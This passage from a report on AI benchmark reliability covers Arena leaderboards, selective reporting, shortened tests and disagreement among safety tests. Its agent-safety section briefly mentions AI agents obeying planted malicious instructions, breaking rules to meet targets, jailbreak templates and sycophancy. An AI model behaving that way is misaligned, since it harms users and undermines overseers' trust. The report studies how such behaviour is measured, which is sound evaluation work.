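Companies whose models appear more often on the Arena also collect more of its prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI have each received about a fifth of all the data. Old prompts help companies prepare their models for new ones, because 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

To see how much such data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in the share of Arena data in the training set. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, with a second model as the judge:

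| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge did not improve. Part of the gain may be useful to people who ask the same sorts of questions as Arena visitors. For anyone else, a lead from this kind of training is systematic error, which more votes would not remove. The experiment shows what is possible with Arena data, but not that any company trained this way.

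Removing models from the site can also distort the ranking. The Bradley–Terry model ranks systems that were never compared directly by using their results against shared opponents, which works only if the conditions of comparison stay the same. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped appearing while the mix of prompts was changing. In a simulation with four models, they withdrew one halfway through as the prompts shifted between kinds of task. The final order differed from the order when all four stayed in. More votes among the remaining models would not fix this, because the withdrawn model is never tested on the new prompts.

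### Choosing which results to publish

Developers also choose which benchmarks to mention when they announce a model. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, listed every benchmark in 139 announcements that 11 developers made in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared with only one model. The most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

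A buyer who compares two announcements will therefore often find few benchmarks in common. Announcements may also classify the same benchmark differently. Only 53.7% of those that used LiveCodeBench, a programming test, presented it as a coding result, and others listed it under reasoning or agents. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks that it had created.

Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, but developers often publish more results in longer technical documents. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a paper on software design tests, included those documents in a newer survey of six developers from October 2025 to October 2026, and still found 26 different public coding benchmarks across 39 releases. For some qualities, though, developers use very few benchmarks. In a sample of recent releases, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that developers who reported on social bias used either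 BBQ alone or BBQ and one other benchmark.

None of these surveys can show how many bad results developers left out, and a missing score is weak evidence that a model did badly, because there are also innocent reasons to omit one. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading developers no longer report MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500, because the best models all score too high to be told apart. Indian models do best on these tests, but a buyer can't use them to compare an Indian model with the newest American ones. The paper adds that a developer may also omit a result because of cost or for strategic reasons.

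Even without bad faith, reporting only the best results can create a lead where there is none. Suppose a supplier compares its system with a rival on ten tests of 500 questions each. The two systems are equally good on every test, and the measured gap on each test has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the supplier reports only its three best results, it will show an average lead of about 1.9 points. Model releases don't give confidence intervals with their benchmark gains, according to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026). Ordinary confidence intervals would not account for the selection of the best results.

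Longer tests would remove that lead, but only because the two systems are equally good at everything. If the true gap between them varied from test to test, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points, the supplier's three best results would show an average lead of about 3.7 points. The lead would still be about 3.2 points if every test had unlimited questions. In that case, each of the three reported gaps would be exactly right, and a buyer would need to see the other seven results to learn that the systems were equal overall.

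## Experiments with shortened tests

Testing an AI system on every question of every benchmark is expensive. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports that developers now publish results on 40 or more benchmarks for a single model and run the same tests many times before its release. Evaluators therefore look for shortcuts, such as asking only some of the questions, letting a program pick each question based on the answers so far, or skipping a test and predicting its score from other tests. Each shortcut is a proxy for a longer test, which is itself a proxy for the target. One of these methods provides a real example of scale stretching.

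### How few questions are enough

*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) reports that 100 chosen questions, less than 1% of the general knowledge test MMLU, predict a model's full score with an average error under 2%. That is accurate enough to estimate roughly where a model ranks, but not to choose between leading candidates two points apart.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how often a short test puts two models in the same order as the full benchmark. Using published results from several hundred models, they looked for the smallest gap between two models at which a short test ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time. With only ten questions, the best method of choosing questions needed a gap of 3 points on MMLU, 3.5 on its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and 6 or more on two other benchmarks. For two models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro,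 no method ranked them correctly more than 65% of the time with ten questions. With 500 questions, several methods were right more than 90% of the time, including choosing questions at random.

The results were worse for models of similar ability. Among 32 models of the same size, most scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro, and 51% of the pairs were within five points of each other. No 25-question test could order those pairs reliably. Even with 1,000 questions, the order remained doubtful for the 21% of pairs within two points of each other.

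A short test also strengthens the winner's curse. If ten systems each have a true score of 80% and their errors are independent, the expected top score is about 88.7% on a 50-question test and 82.8% on a 500-question test.

### A high rank correlation with the wrong winner

Studies of short tests usually report Spearman's rank correlation with the full test:

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

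Here $n$ is the number of systems and $d$ is the difference between a system's two ranks. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical. Suppose a short test of ten systems ranks the best system fourth, moves the next three up one place each, and ranks the rest correctly. The correlation is still 0.93. If the test instead swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list, the correlation is 0.94. Like measurement reliability, a rank correlation can be high mainly because some of the systems are far apart.

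*HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) tests retrieval models, which search a collection for documents relevant to a query. Tateno shortened 551 existing tasks, cutting each to at most a couple of hundred queries and about 10,000 documents. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.97 to 0.98 with those from three full benchmarks. Tateno then redrew the tasks 2,000 times to see how stable the order was. The models in second, third and fourth place were about 0.1 points apart and swapped places in 31% to 45% of the draws, while models about a point apart almost never did. Tateno advises against treating a lead of less than one point as a difference in rank. Even a one-point threshold may be too low, because the redrawing didn't vary the queries and documents within each task.

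On one task, shortening the test also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 65 points to 25. The official scores ranged from 27.5 to 92.9, while scores on the short version ranged from 74.1 to 99.1. Weak models do better on the short version because its smaller collection contains fewer misleading documents. A pass mark set for the full task would therefore be useless on the short one.

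### Random samples and unfamiliar systems

An evaluator can use the results of older models to find informative questions, rather than choosing them at random, or to learn how the answers to a few questions predict the full score. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. They split the models at random into old ones, with complete results, and new ones, which answered only 50 questions. They then repeated the comparison with the weakest half of the models as the old ones and the top 30% as the new ones. The table gives the average error in the estimated score.

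| Method, 50 questions | New models similar to the old | New models stronger than the old |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, with regression | 2.7 points | 12.8 points |
| Item response theory (most accurate version) | 3.3 points | 4.7 points |
| Random sample with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

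The regression learns a weight for each of the 50 questions. This works very well when the new models resemble the old ones, and choosing the questions carefully adds little. But weights that suit weak models can be badly wrong for strong ones, and a buyer usually wants to compare new, strong systems.

The last method in the table avoids most of this problem. It uses the old models' results to predict how the new one would do on every question, then adjusts the sample average for how hard the sample was:

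$$\hat{s} = \bar{s}_{\text{asked}} + \frac{N-n}{N}\left(\bar{g}_{\text{unasked}} - \bar{g}_{\text{asked}}\right)$$

The first term is the new model's actual average on the $n$ questions it answered. The $g$ terms are its average predicted scores, one for the rest of the $N$ questions and one for those $n$. If the predictions are too low by the same amount on every question, the error cancels.

Zhang and colleagues also say that a random sample twice as large beats every other method. Their own averages don't support this for similar models, where the error was 3.3 points with 100 random questions and 2.7 points with the best method and 50 questions. The case for random sampling is better for stronger models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) repeated that comparison with other methods, and again only the corrected sample did as well as a plain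 random one. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reports that drawing many random subsets and keeping the best works about as well as more elaborate methods, and better when only a few models have complete results.

Tests can also be shortened by using fewer datasets. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) used five well-chosen time-series datasets to produce a ranking that had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from 112 datasets. For recommender systems, carefully chosen datasets did barely better than randomly chosen ones.

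A shortened test can be poor at judging whether models reach a pass mark and still rank them well, because errors that raise or lower all the scores together don't change the order. Yauney and colleagues found that one way of choosing 100 MMLU-Pro questions estimated scores less accurately than random sampling but ordered pairs of models better.

### How an adaptive test chooses questions

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, treats each answer as evidence about a hidden quality called latent ability. On a safety test, this is the system's general tendency to respond safely. In the common two-parameter version, the probability that a system with ability $\theta$ responds safely to item $j$ is

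$$P_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}$$

The difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which a system has a 50% chance of responding safely. The discrimination $a_j$ is how sharply that chance rises with ability near that point. An analyst estimates both from the responses of many models.

An item tells the evaluator most when its result is hard to predict and it discriminates sharply. The formula for this information is

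$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2 \, P_j(\theta)\,(1 - P_j(\theta))$$

For a system with ability 1, an item with difficulty 1 and discrimination 2 provides 1 unit of information. The same item with discrimination 1 provides only 0.25. If the discrimination stays at 2 but the difficulty rises to 3, the information drops to 0.07, because the system will almost certainly answer it incorrectly.

An adaptive test starts by assuming the system has average ability and gives it the most informative item for that level. A safe response raises the ability estimate and an unsafe one lowers it. The test then picks the most informative remaining item for the new estimate, and repeats this until it reaches its item limit. Two very different systems will therefore get different items.

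The method assumes that a system's results on different items are independent once its ability is known. *Enough is enough measuring diminishing returns to benchmark*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that leftover correlations between items make extra items less informative than the theory implies. Even if these correlations average only 0.01, 500 items are worth about 83 independent ones under the usual formula for correlated measurements.

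### Short versions of six safety benchmarks

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied adaptive testing to six safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, they set aside ten models, estimated the items' difficulty and discrimination using the remaining models, and compared the adaptive ranking of the ten with their ranking on the full test. They repeated this for 70 to 100 random choices of the ten. The table shows how many items the adaptive test needed to reach an average rank correlation of 0.90, and how well a random sample of the same number of items did.

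| Benchmark | Items in full test | Items in adaptive test | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 (target not reached) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

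The adaptive test reached 0.90 on five of the six benchmarks. It cut the number of items by at least 80% on each of those five, and by 99.9% on AIR-Bench. On HarmBench, a random sample did just as well. On SafetyBench, the longest benchmark, random sampling reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test had not reached it after 3,000.

These are large savings for someone who wants to sort a varied group of models. They don't help much in choosing among the top few, since with a correlation of 0.90 among ten models, the wrong one could still rank first. The ten models also came from the same pool as the rest, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method works on a system stronger than any in that pool. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, item response theory lost its advantage over random sampling in that situation, though it didn't fail as badly as regression.

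Shortening the tests may also save little money. Spagliardi and colleagues ran SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio in full on 29 models for about $100, or less than $4 per model. They recommend item response theory for benchmarks that evaluators will reuse many times or that need expensive human judges, and suggest running the full test for a one-off evaluation. The council is making a single purchase, so it would run the full test under this advice.

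### How four points can become nearly five units

The latent scale separates systems whose ordinary scores are almost the same. On the Anthropic Red Team set, 67 of the 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the 1,000 prompts. Their latent scores range from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that two models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can therefore differ by nearly five units on the latent scale. One unit is one standard deviation of the distribution of abilities that the method assumes before using any data.

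Most of this stretching comes from the shape of the scale. The log-odds of a safe response are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is 3.1 for a score of 0.957 and 6.9 for a score of 0.999. The gap of 4.2 percentage points becomes 3.8 units. If every item had the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, the latent gap would be exactly that. The same 4.2 points in the middle of the scale, between 47.9% and 52.1%, would be a gap of only 0.17.

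There is a good reason for the stretch. The first system failed on 43 prompts and the second on one, so the first failed 43 times as often. To a buyer worried about dangerous answers, "96% against 100%" makes that difference look too small. But the position of the safer system rests on a single failure:

| Score | Failures in 1,000 | Log-odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.7% | 43 | 3.1 | 2.8 to 3.4 |
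| 99.8% | 2 | 6.2 | 4.9 to 8.3 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 6.9 | 5.2 to 10.6 |

The information formula explains the wide intervals. If every item has a discrimination of 1, the whole set provides about 41 units of information on the first system and only 1 on the system that almost never fails. The standard error is one over the square root of the information, so it is about 0.16 for the first system and 1 for the second.

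A split of 43 failures to one leaves almost no doubt about which system is safer on prompts like these, but the size of the difference is uncertain. If the failures are independent, the true ratio of failure rates could be anywhere from about 7 to more than 1,700.

The last two rows of the table are more worrying. Systems with one and two failures are 0.69 apart in log-odds, which is as large as the gap between 50% and 67%. A gap that size would take 167 prompts in the middle of the scale, but here it takes one, and equally safe systems would often differ by one prompt. A single disputed verdict from the judge could create the whole gap, but would move the system with 43 failures by only 0.02. The researchers also counted every response below the judge's top safety category as unsafe, so a failure was not necessarily a dangerous answer.

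Converting scores to log-odds doesn't change which system comes first on a single test. It can change the winner when a buyer combines tests. Suppose that the council gives two systems two safety tests of 1,000 prompts each:

| | Failures, test 1 | Failures, test 2 | Average score | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 1 | 200 | 89.95% | 4.1 |
| System Q | 10 | 150 | 92.0% | 3.2 |

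Q ranks higher on the ordinary scale because it has 41 fewer failures in total. P ranks higher on the log-odds scale, where its nine fewer failures on the first test outweigh its 50 extra failures on the second. That weighting would be reasonable if failures on the first test were much more harmful, but the formula doesn't account for harm. A rise in success rate from 90% to 98.9% is as large in log-odds as a rise from 99.9% to 99.99%, yet the first prevents 89,000 failures per million requests and the second prevents 900.

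### Predicting a score without running the test

Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. They estimated the missing scores with a statistical model that gives each AI model and each benchmark an overall level and describes the remaining pattern with two factors. When they hid known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points.

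The predictions also put most pairs of models in the right order. The median share of correctly ordered pairs across benchmarks was 83.8% for all pairs, 88.0% for pairs at least two points apart and 92.1% for pairs at least five points apart. Because these are medians, they don't give an exact figure for closer pairs. If they were simple averages over all pairs, the predictions would be right for only about 56% of pairs less than five points apart, little better than chance. The predicted top tenth of models included 72.4% of the true top tenth.

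Such predictions are most likely to miss whatever is unusual about a system. If the council's two finalists had identical scores on every test they had taken, they would get the same predicted score on housing benefit questions, even if only one had learned the regulations. Safety may be particularly hard to predict. A typical benchmark in the collection had a correlation of 0.97 with its best single predictor among the others. The lowest such correlation, 0.62, was for a suite of safety tests.

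A language model can make similar predictions. Given a few scores from comparable models, GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.5 points when it was also given the real names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points when it was not. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute the difference to information GPT-5.5 already had about those models and benchmarks. A buyer who relied on such a prediction would partly be choosing by reputation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn that predictions from published scores, many of which come from the models' developers, may differ from the results of a controlled test.

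### Agreement with the full test and with the target

All these experiments treat the full test as the right answer. Suppose that a short test has a correlation of 0.9 with the full test, and the full test has a correlation of 0.5 with performance on the job. The correlation between the short test and the job can then be anything in the range

$$0.9 \times 0.5 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.9^2)(1-0.5^2)}$$

or from 0.07 to 0.83. A short test could even predict the job better than the full one, for example if the questions it dropped were faulty or irrelevant.

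In Tateno's results, the best model for searching Japanese text ranked 28th of 38 overall, and an old keyword-matching method that ranked 24th came first on two sets of long documents. Even if a short test reproduced the overall ranking perfectly, a buyer with either job who relied on it would have chosen the wrong system. It is also unclear whether the full safety tests measure safety. On WMDP-Bio, which asks about biology relevant to weapons, a wrong answer counts as safe, so a system that knew little biology would score highly even on a perfect short version.

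## Experiments that compare safety tests with one another

Even when a safety test is long and precise, another safety test may put a different system first. Researchers have looked for this by giving the same models several safety tests and comparing the rankings. Most of the disagreement they found is a problem of validity, since a lead on one test may not mean that a system is safer in general. More questions of the same kind would not remove this disagreement, so it differs from the random error behind the winner's curse. Part of the disagreement is also scale stretching, since changing the scorer can widen, shrink or reverse a gap.

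In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check the validity of tests. Tests meant to measure the same quality should rank candidates in a similar order (convergent validity), and their rankings should agree less with those from tests meant to measure other qualities (discriminant validity).

### Five sets of prompts, five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, compared five benchmarks of harmful requests, each made up of a set of prompts and a scorer. All five draw their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers, so they should measure much the same thing. The researchers applied every scorer to the responses to every prompt set, which gave 25 combinations, and did this for 13 open models. Four were ordinary chat models, three were versions altered to stop them refusing, and six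 were versions with extra training, some of it in fields such as finance or medicine.

Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers marked the same answer. Differences between scorers on one prompt set are therefore not due to luck in the responses. The differences were very large for the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

| Scorer | What it looks for | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
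| ForbiddenQuestions | Any kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A response that clearly breaks the policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then measured how much a model's unsafe rate changed when they varied one part of the test. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 points across prompt sets. They call the comparison suggestive, because the scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models and the result was borderline significant (p = 0.05). The gap was also smaller for the ordinary chat models, which are the ones most buyers would consider.

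The judges in these scorers are old, and the one behind the 97% figure, ChatGLM2-6B, is also small. But newer judges also disagree with each other. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, reports that GPT-4o marked 12.1% of 190 responses as full compliance with a harmful request, while GPT-5.2 marked 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements about full compliance, GPT-4o marked the response as full compliance and GPT-5.2 did not.

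If a harsher scorer added the same number of failures to every system, it would not change the ranking. It changes the ranking when systems fail in different ways. The council's safety test of 200 prompts could produce these results:

| | Safe responses | Explains the harm but gives no usable detail | Gives usable harmful detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 186 | 4 | 10 |
| System B | 174 | 20 | 6 |

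A scorer that counts only usable detail as unsafe gives A 95% and B 97%. A scorer that also counts explanations as unsafe gives A 93% and B 87%. B goes from two points ahead to six points behind, although both scorers judged the same responses. With a pass mark of 95%, both systems pass under the first scorer and neither passes under the second. The council has to decide which kind of failure would hurt residents, and it can't settle that by testing more prompts.

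### Which models change places

Khan and Hadfield-Menell left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer when they ranked the models, because it labeled nearly everything unsafe. Under the other combinations, the top and bottom of the ranking barely changed. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the three altered models were always among the four least safe.

The ranks of the models in the middle varied much more, with standard deviations between 1.3 and 2.6 places for seven of them. One finance model's rank varied by nine places among 13 models. If two models' ranks vary independently, each with a standard deviation of two places, the model that ranks one place higher on average will rank lower about 36% of the time. Some of this variation is probably sampling error, since the prompt sets contain different questions and each model answered each question only once.

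Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The table shows the average rank correlation between different benchmarks on the same type of harm, and between different types of harm within one benchmark. Under Campbell and Fiske's criterion, the first correlation should be higher.

| Type of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
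| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Only four of the ten types met the criterion, all by small margins. The benchmarks agreed well on fraud, where it is fairly clear what a harmful answer contains. They agreed poorly on privacy, where the scorers differed on cases such as a general explanation of how people misuse surveillance cameras. This is a problem for a council whose assistant will handle residents' incomes and addresses, because a small lead on one privacy test is weak evidence of which system would lead on another.

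The researchers matched types of harm across benchmarks by their labels, so prompts labelled "privacy" in two benchmarks may cover different things. They also could not separate the effects of the judge, the rubric and the cut-off, because each scorer combined all three.

### The same question with and without answer options

Changing only the format of test items can reverse which of two models scores higher. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same 220 items, once as multiple-choice questions and once without the options. The largest change was on a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe. The table shows how often each model resisted.

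| Model | Multiple choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32% | 49% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15% | 29% |

The experiment used multiple-choice and open-ended questions. GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 15 points in one format and trailed it by 15 in the other. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the gaps nearly vanished in the open-ended format, so the order hardly mattered there. DeepSeek V3.2 led GPT-5.2 by 6.7 points on the multiple-choice version and by 0.8 on the open-ended one. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a judge model marked the open-ended ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the scorer. The open-ended format is probably closer to actual use for a buyer whose users will type their own questions.

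Gringras's main study scored 60,112 responses from six leading models from February 2026 on four safety benchmarks. Each model was tested answering directly and working in each of three scaffolds. Two scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than a point. The third, which splits a question into parts and hands them to separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, partly because the copies usually didn't get the answer options. The effects varied widely between models. On the sycophancy test, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8.

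A scoring bug in a side experiment widened the gap between two scaffolds on a test of factual recall. When a response contained no clear answer, the scoring program looked for a single capital letter and sometimes took the pronoun "I" as the answer. The scaffolds differed by 48 points before Gringras fixed the bug and by 15 points afterward.

#### How far to trust an average of safety tests

Gringras used generalizability theory to estimate the measurement reliability of an average of several safety tests, treating both the benchmarks and the scaffolds as samples from a larger set. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

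The best guess at a true gap is the measured gap times the reliability, so at a reliability of 0.251, a two-point lead on the average would imply a true lead of about half a point. The true lead would be nearly 1.8 points at the upper end of the interval and zero at the lower end. Other reasonable versions of the analysis gave reliabilities of 0, 0.37 and 0.58. These data can't establish whether the average is reliable, mainly because the calculation uses only five models, excluding a sixth with missing results.

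Gringras concludes that a single safety number should not decide whether a model is released. This holds whichever end of the interval is closer to the truth, because the person deciding would not know which end that was. Adding tests would improve reliability slowly. If the estimate of 0.251 is accurate, Gringras projects a reliability of 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight ways of running the models.

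### How often a lead carries over

The chance that a lead survives a change of test depends on its size and on how strongly the two tests agree. Let $r$ be the correlation between two tests' true scores, and let $d$ be one system's lead on the first test, in standard deviations of the scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the chance that the same system also leads on the second test is

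$$\Phi\left(\frac{r\,d}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Lead on the first test | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 51% | 53% | 57% |
| 1 standard deviation | 57% | 66% | 83% |
| 2 standard deviations | 64% | 79% | 97% |

If the candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the first row of the table corresponds to a two-point lead. Whether a lead that small carries over to the other test is close to a coin toss at every correlation in the table, even with unlimited questions on both tests. A large lead carries over reliably only if the two tests are strongly correlated.

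Tests of ability agree strongly. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.79 among 12 academic and economic benchmarks, with every pair positively correlated. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* makes the broadest comparison between ability tests and safety tests. Its researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the analysis. They found that rankings on tests of the same ability, such as reasoning, correlated consistently, but for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between tests of the same property were often close to zero or negative.

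In a regression on pairs of tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, having the same format for marking answers predicted agreement about twice as strongly as being meant to measure the same concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Tests of bias followed the same pattern, with one benchmark's results for gender and race resembling each other more than two benchmarks' results for gender did.

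Two sound tests could rank systems differently because they measure different parts of safety, so weak agreement does not prove that the tests are bad. The paper compares safety with the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together. If the tests do measure different parts of safety, a buyer needs the results for each part, because a single safety ranking would hide them.

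#### Persuasion tests and willingness to try

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, tested whether random error could explain disagreement between tests. They ran nine published tests of persuasion and manipulation on the same 15 models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Seven different models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another.

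Eight of the tests were reliable, meaning that random halves of each test's items ranked the models similarly (reliabilities of 0.82 to 0.99). But the average rank correlation among those eight tests was only 0.25, or 0.29 after correcting for measurement error. This agreement came largely from the weaker models. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller or older models and 0.00 among the five most advanced, though five models is a very small sample.

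Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored refusals as zero, the same as failed attempts to persuade. When they excluded refusals, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34, but this didn't exclude indirect refusals. In a test that asks for a paragraph supporting a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs. When it argued for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

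A model can therefore score low on this test because it can't manipulate people or because it usually refuses to. The difference matters if someone finds a way around the refusals. A buyer who chose the model with the lowest score could end up with one of the most persuasive models on the list.

### Safety tests for agents

An AI agent can send emails or delete files, so its safety tests cover what it does as well as what it writes. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 recent models on four of these tests. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks on request. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. ODCV-Bench measures whether it breaks rules to meet a target.

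Kendall's $W$ measures how well the tests' rankings of the models agree. It is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. Here it was 0.10, which gives no evidence that the tests agree. Part of the reason is that ten of the 12 models resisted every attack in InjecAgent, so that test hardly ranks them.

The AgentDojo results are hard to believe. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every hidden instruction in InjecAgent but, according to the published scores, obeyed every one in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues say this is because very capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones. Scores recorded in reverse would produce the same pattern. Recalculated with a correction for ties, $W$ is about 0.19 using the published scores and about 0.56 with the AgentDojo scores reversed. Among the 11 models with results on all four tests,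 Grok 4.20 would then be the least safe on every test. Unless someone rules out a reversal, this study is weak evidence that agent tests disagree.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports safety tests on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. The tests included AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, which asks a model to read records of agents' behaviour and say which are unsafe. Across 18 models, the rank correlation between doing well on AgentHarm and recognising harmless records in R-Judge was +0.02. Across the first seven, it had been -0.64, which looked like a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognising harmless behaviour.

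Chance is enough to explain the first result. When the true correlation is zero, the standard error of a rank correlation among $n$ models is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

which is 0.41 for seven models. A quarter of the random groups of seven that the researchers drew from their 18 had correlations of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. The standard error is still 0.24 for 18 models and 0.29 for the 13 in the study by Khan and Hadfield-Menell. It falls to 0.14 for 53 models. Most studies in this field are therefore too small to tell a moderate correlation from none, and leaving out one developer's models moved the figure of +0.02 anywhere from -0.22 to +0.39.

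The individual results show more clearly why one of these scores can't replace another. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm. It was also the worst at recognising harmless records, calling 96% of them unsafe. AgentHarm counts an attempt at a harmful task as safe if the agent fails to complete it, so a model can score well because it is incompetent.

R-Judge's official score has a similar weakness. It is the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a model that calls every record unsafe gets

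$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527, so this useless strategy scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Agreement was much better between two tests of similar behaviour. Wang and colleagues also measured how often models complied with forbidden requests under three well-known "jailbreak" templates (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). After they adjusted for general knowledge, the models' ranking on this test correlated with their ranking on AgentHarm at 0.72. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but the result suggests that a model's lead on one test can carry over to another test of the same kind of harm.

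### Safety scores and general ability

A system can also lead on a safety test because it is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues named this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined 12 ability benchmarks into one capability score and correlated it with models' scores on tests that developers and researchers were using to measure safety or alignment. Among chat models, the correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a conversation test, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. The ability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so these two tests looked much like additional ability tests. A developer could train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety.

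Those models are now more than two years old, and the results of newer studies are less uniform. In Wang and colleagues' data, the overlap depended on how they scored the same R-Judge answers. A score that credits a model for catching unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while a score based only on harmless records had a correlation of 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 in the first nine models, which is another reason to be cautious about small samples. Among the persuasion tests, the correlation with ability ranged from -0.57 to 0.90, and it was negative where capable models declined the task.

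BBQ, a bias test, also partly measures reading comprehension. In a typical item, a man and a woman often go to the gym, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may pick the man because it is biased or because its reading comprehension is poor. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports that rankings by BBQ accuracy resemble rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. If system A leads B by two points on BBQ, A may only be better at reading comprehension. The council may value that, but it would be wrong to advertise A as less biased.

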